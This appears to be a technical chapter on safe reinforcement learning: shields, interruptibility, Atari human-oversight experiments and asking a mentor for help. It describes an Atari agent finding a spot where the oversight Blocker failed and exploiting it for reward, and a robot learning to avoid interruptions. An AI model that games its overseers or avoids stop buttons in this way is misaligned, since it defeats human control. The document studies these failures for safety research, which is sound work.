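Later savings can still make the larger experiment worthwhile if a failure is merely expensive, but they can't make up for a death. Running slow for 280,000 steps would have broken about 1,400 machines, 4,200 fewer than the fast runs broke. If the results persuade the engineer to switch from fast to slow, the fleet saves that many machines over the next 280,000 steps.

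### Ways to avoid dangerous trials

One could require accuracy only at the pairs that the shielded agent can reach. This is enough for safety if the critic doesn't underestimate the cost at the other pairs, including those with blocked actions. As shown earlier, if the entry for the blocked action fast stays at zero, the estimated minimal cost of slow converges to 0.005 instead of 0.0478. If the entry for fast is too high instead, it doesn't affect the minimum in the target, and the estimate for slow converges to the correct value.

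Pessimistic initial values produce such overestimates. Suppose both entries start at 1, the highest possible cost, and the designer names slow as the backup action. The agent runs slow and learns its cost correctly. Fast has a minimal cost of 0.0622, so a shield with a limit of 0.07 on each action should permit it. But the shield blocks fast forever, because the agent never tries it and its entry stays at 1.

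Pessimism is also unsafe if nobody knows a good backup action. Suppose both entries start at 1, and the backup policy takes the action with the lowest estimate, breaking the initial tie by running fast. The first success lowers the entry for fast below 1, and the policy never tries slow after that. With suitable step sizes, the entry for fast converges to 0.169, the cost of always running fast, while the entry for slow stays at 1. The backup policy therefore always takes the riskier action, even though neither limiting value is too low.

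Even inexact prior knowledge can replace trials. If the engineer knows that slow has a minimal cost of 0.0478 and that fast breaks the machine at most 3% of the time, the engineer can calculate that the minimal cost of fast is at most 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.0478 ≈ 0.072, so a shield with a limit of 0.08 can permit fast before the agent has tried it. With full knowledge of the dynamics, as in ProbShield and RECREG's exact mode, the shield needs no learned critic.

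In a simulator, the agent can try everything without causing harm, but the critic converges to the simulator's values. To guarantee an error below half the cost gap on the real machine, the simulator's failure probability for fast must be correct to within 0.00072, even if training adds no error. Checking this on real machines takes the same 280,000 trials, so a simulator reduces the harm only if other evidence, such as tests of individual parts, supports its accuracy. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) adds that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and describes tasks involving people as the most safety-critical.

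Making dangerous trials rarer doesn't reduce their total harm, because the bound still requires the same number of them. If the agent runs fast only once every thousand steps, it needs 280 million steps and still breaks as many machines. Supervision reduces the harm only if the supervisor can stop a trial before it does damage, but then the outcome is never observed and the critic has to learn from the supervisor's judgement instead.

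### Interruptions that leave room for exploration

A person with a stop button overrides an agent much as a shield does. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study how to keep such interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, people shut the robot down outside and carry it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it may learn to stay indoors.

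In their model, an interruption replaces the agent's policy with another policy. In state s, this happens with probability θ_t · I(s). The function I, with values between 0 and 1, specifies when to interrupt, and θ_t is an upper limit on how reliably the interruption takes effect. A policy π is safely interruptible, in the stronger of their two senses, if for every I and every interruption policy there is a sequence θ_t tending to 1 such that

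V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1

Here h_t is the history of the interrupted agent up to time t. V^π(h_t) is the value of following π from then on without interruptions, and V*(h_t) is the best achievable value from the same point. In the limit, the agent must act optimally, as if nobody will interrupt it again.

Q-learning can satisfy this definition because its target uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next. Interruptions change which state-action pairs the agent updates but not the values it converges to. Sarsa, a similar algorithm whose target uses the actual next action, does not satisfy it. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with γ = 0.5 in which the agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8. It can also visit a second state and earn 1 per step, for a total of 2, but an interruption there forces an action that earns nothing.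 If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second option is worth at most 1.75, and Sarsa learns to avoid it. Sarsa no longer has this problem if the next action in its target is drawn from the agent's uninterrupted policy.

Q-learning still has to try every pair infinitely often, and interrupting it with certainty in some states can prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ_t below 1. If n is the number of visits to a state so far, one suitable schedule for that state is

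ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where ε is the probability of choosing an action at random, and c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. On the nth visit, the agent escapes interruption with probability at least c′/√n and then explores with probability c/√n. With m actions, it tries each one with probability at least cc′/(mn). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so it tries every action infinitely often.

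Another valid schedule uses the same values, ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, in every state. With c′ = 1, about 7% of the intended interruptions still fail after a million steps. Under the first schedule, 0.1% fail after a million visits to a state.

The trials can accumulate very slowly. Suppose the engineer replaces broken machines immediately, and an operator tries to interrupt every step to make the machine run slow. With the first schedule and c = c′ = 1, an agent that prefers the fast setting uses it about 2,000 times in a million visits and breaks about 40 machines. An agent that minimises cost prefers the slow setting, so it runs the machine fast only when it explores on a step where the interruption fails, which happens about seven times in a million visits. It would need about 10^243,000 visits to collect 280,000 fast runs. The theorem preserves the coverage condition by making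 the stop button slightly unreliable, but it gives no useful error bound at any realistic time.

The theorem for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Orseau and Armstrong suggest using interruptions to take control of a robot whose misbehaviour may have irreversible consequences, but this assumption rules out such consequences. It fails, for example, if a machine can break and nobody can repair or replace it.

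### Safety in the limit and safety by a deadline

A guarantee about the limit allows any amount of harm before then, and it may not even count permanent harm as failure. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that some definitions of optimality compare the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. Under these definitions, an agent that has made every future equally bad counts as optimal, because no action could do better.

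Cohen argues in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* that even a well-designed agent may have only an asymptotic guarantee of safety. Suppose an agent correctly learns what people value from its observations. Since it can learn almost any set of values, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so any finite sequence of false observations has a positive probability. The agent therefore can't be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Cohen expects it to be safe in the limit, because the observed frequency of flipped bits converges to a small number, and a competent learner should be able to handle errors at that rate.

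A commenter objects to the title because the lack of a stronger result so far doesn't mean that none exists. The commenter thinks one should be able to use Cohen's assumptions to prove a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, which would show that by time T the agent is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ falls as T grows. The commenter expects this to work in Markov decision processes but probably not in general environments.

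The cosmic-ray argument is compatible with such a bound. If the chance of a fatal sequence were one in a trillion per year, the chance of one within a century would be at most one in ten billion. Over an infinite lifetime, a constant and independent yearly chance would make the event certain. But another comment suggests that an agent with more data would need more false evidence to change its mind. If the yearly chances fell so quickly that their sum was small, the agent could be safe forever with high probability, as in the union bound over time.

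A PAC-type bound describes the agent's performance by time T, but it doesn't by itself limit the harm before then, and the agent may have to explore dangerous actions to achieve it. Another commenter describes delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent defers to an advisor when it isn't confident that an action is safe. The analysis assumes a finite Markov decision process and an advisor who never falls into a trap and has at least a small probability of taking the optimal action. The resulting bound covers the reward lost during learning, including losses from early mistakes.

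### Human intervention in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested an early form of human oversight on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The agent received a penalty for each catastrophic action it attempted. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the rest of training.

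| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, which excludes mistakes whose effects appear much later.

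They also trained agents without a Blocker, using large penalties for catastrophes, but these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the main reason was forgetting, as with the earlier network that forgot a dangerous state. An agent trained with the Blocker still attempted catastrophes in about 1% of episodes, and stopped completely only when the researchers froze its network and made it always choose its preferred action. A working Blocker therefore has to stay in place after training.

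In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level and earn more points. An early version of the Blocker seemed to work, but after 16 million frames the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to prevent its death. The Blocker's low average error was then no protection, because the agent was rewarded for returning to a situation in which the Blocker was wrong. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

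With this method, the dangerous examples cost human time instead of damage. The time needed is

time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once every 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days, so training the Blocker takes more human time when the agent behaves more safely. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year of human time.

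### Learning by asking for help

An agent can reduce this workload by deciding for itself when it needs a person's help. That help becomes essential when mistakes are permanent. In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence about either action, and it can't go back to try the other. Experience within a single life therefore can't give it an error bound for both Q-values before it chooses, so it has to get the information in some other way.

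*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore bounds regret instead of a Q-error. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ_t be the probability that the chosen action avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of all the μ_t. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own, for the same inputs. The agent never observes μ_t, because real experience shows only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

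The aim is for this total regret to tend to zero as T grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T. Ordinary online learning requires only that the average regret per step tends to zero. But even an average catastrophe risk of one in 100,000 per step makes catastrophe almost certain over a million steps.

To use a past answer in a new situation, the agent needs some connection between the two. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for all inputs x and x′

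|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. The left side is zero whenever the mentor would take the same action for both inputs, so a sudden jump in risk isn't a problem by itself. Suppose, however, that the machine becomes much more dangerous to run fast above a certain temperature, and the mentor switches to slow exactly there. Just above that temperature, copying the mentor's action from just below it is much riskier than running slow, so the assumption fails unless the inputs represent the two situations as far apart.

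The 2024 paper proves that local generalization alone isn't enough. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help at a vanishing rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The positive result requires a simpler class of possible mentor policies, such as one with finite Littlestone dimension d. This means that some algorithm makes at most d mistakes in predicting the mentor's actions if it sees the correct action after every prediction.

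The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives a more general proof. In outline, the agent works as follows:

1. A prediction algorithm proposes the action it expects from the mentor. It sees the correct answer only at randomly chosen steps, about k in total, which raises the bound on expected mistakes from d to about dT/k.
2. The agent looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took the proposed action.
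3. If that state is more than a distance r away, or there is none, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

A wrong action in the third step reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L · r, because the mentor took that action in a state at most r away. Over the whole run, the expected loss is at most about L · r · dT/k. The agent asks the mentor for help in three cases: random checks, unfamiliar states where its prediction is wrong, and unfamiliar states where its prediction is right. In the last case, the new state is more than r from every stored state with the same action, so a bounded region with n dimensions can fit only about 1/r^n such states for each action.

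Choosing r = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) gives, up to constants and logarithms,

total loss ≈ T^(−1/(2n+2)) and number of questions ≈ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Over a million steps, the second formula gives about 32,000 questions (3% of steps) in one dimension and about 530,000 (53%) in ten. Halving the share of steps with a question takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten. The formula leaves out constants, so these figures show only how the number of questions scales.

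Both r and k depend on the planned length T. The total loss doesn't shrink during a run, since a later good decision can't undo an earlier catastrophe. It tends to zero only as T grows, because an agent planning a longer run uses a smaller r and is more cautious from the start.

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Its setting has no resets and allows infinitely many states, some of which the agent may be unable to leave. It defines regret as the difference in expected total reward between the mentor and the agent from the same starting state. Under similar assumptions, both this regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T.

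The agent does nearly as well as its mentor, who doesn't have to be optimal. The guarantee therefore doesn't require the agent to try every action, but the agent's safety depends on the mentor. A mentor who always ran the machine fast would teach the agent to do the same, and both would break it in about 50 steps on average.
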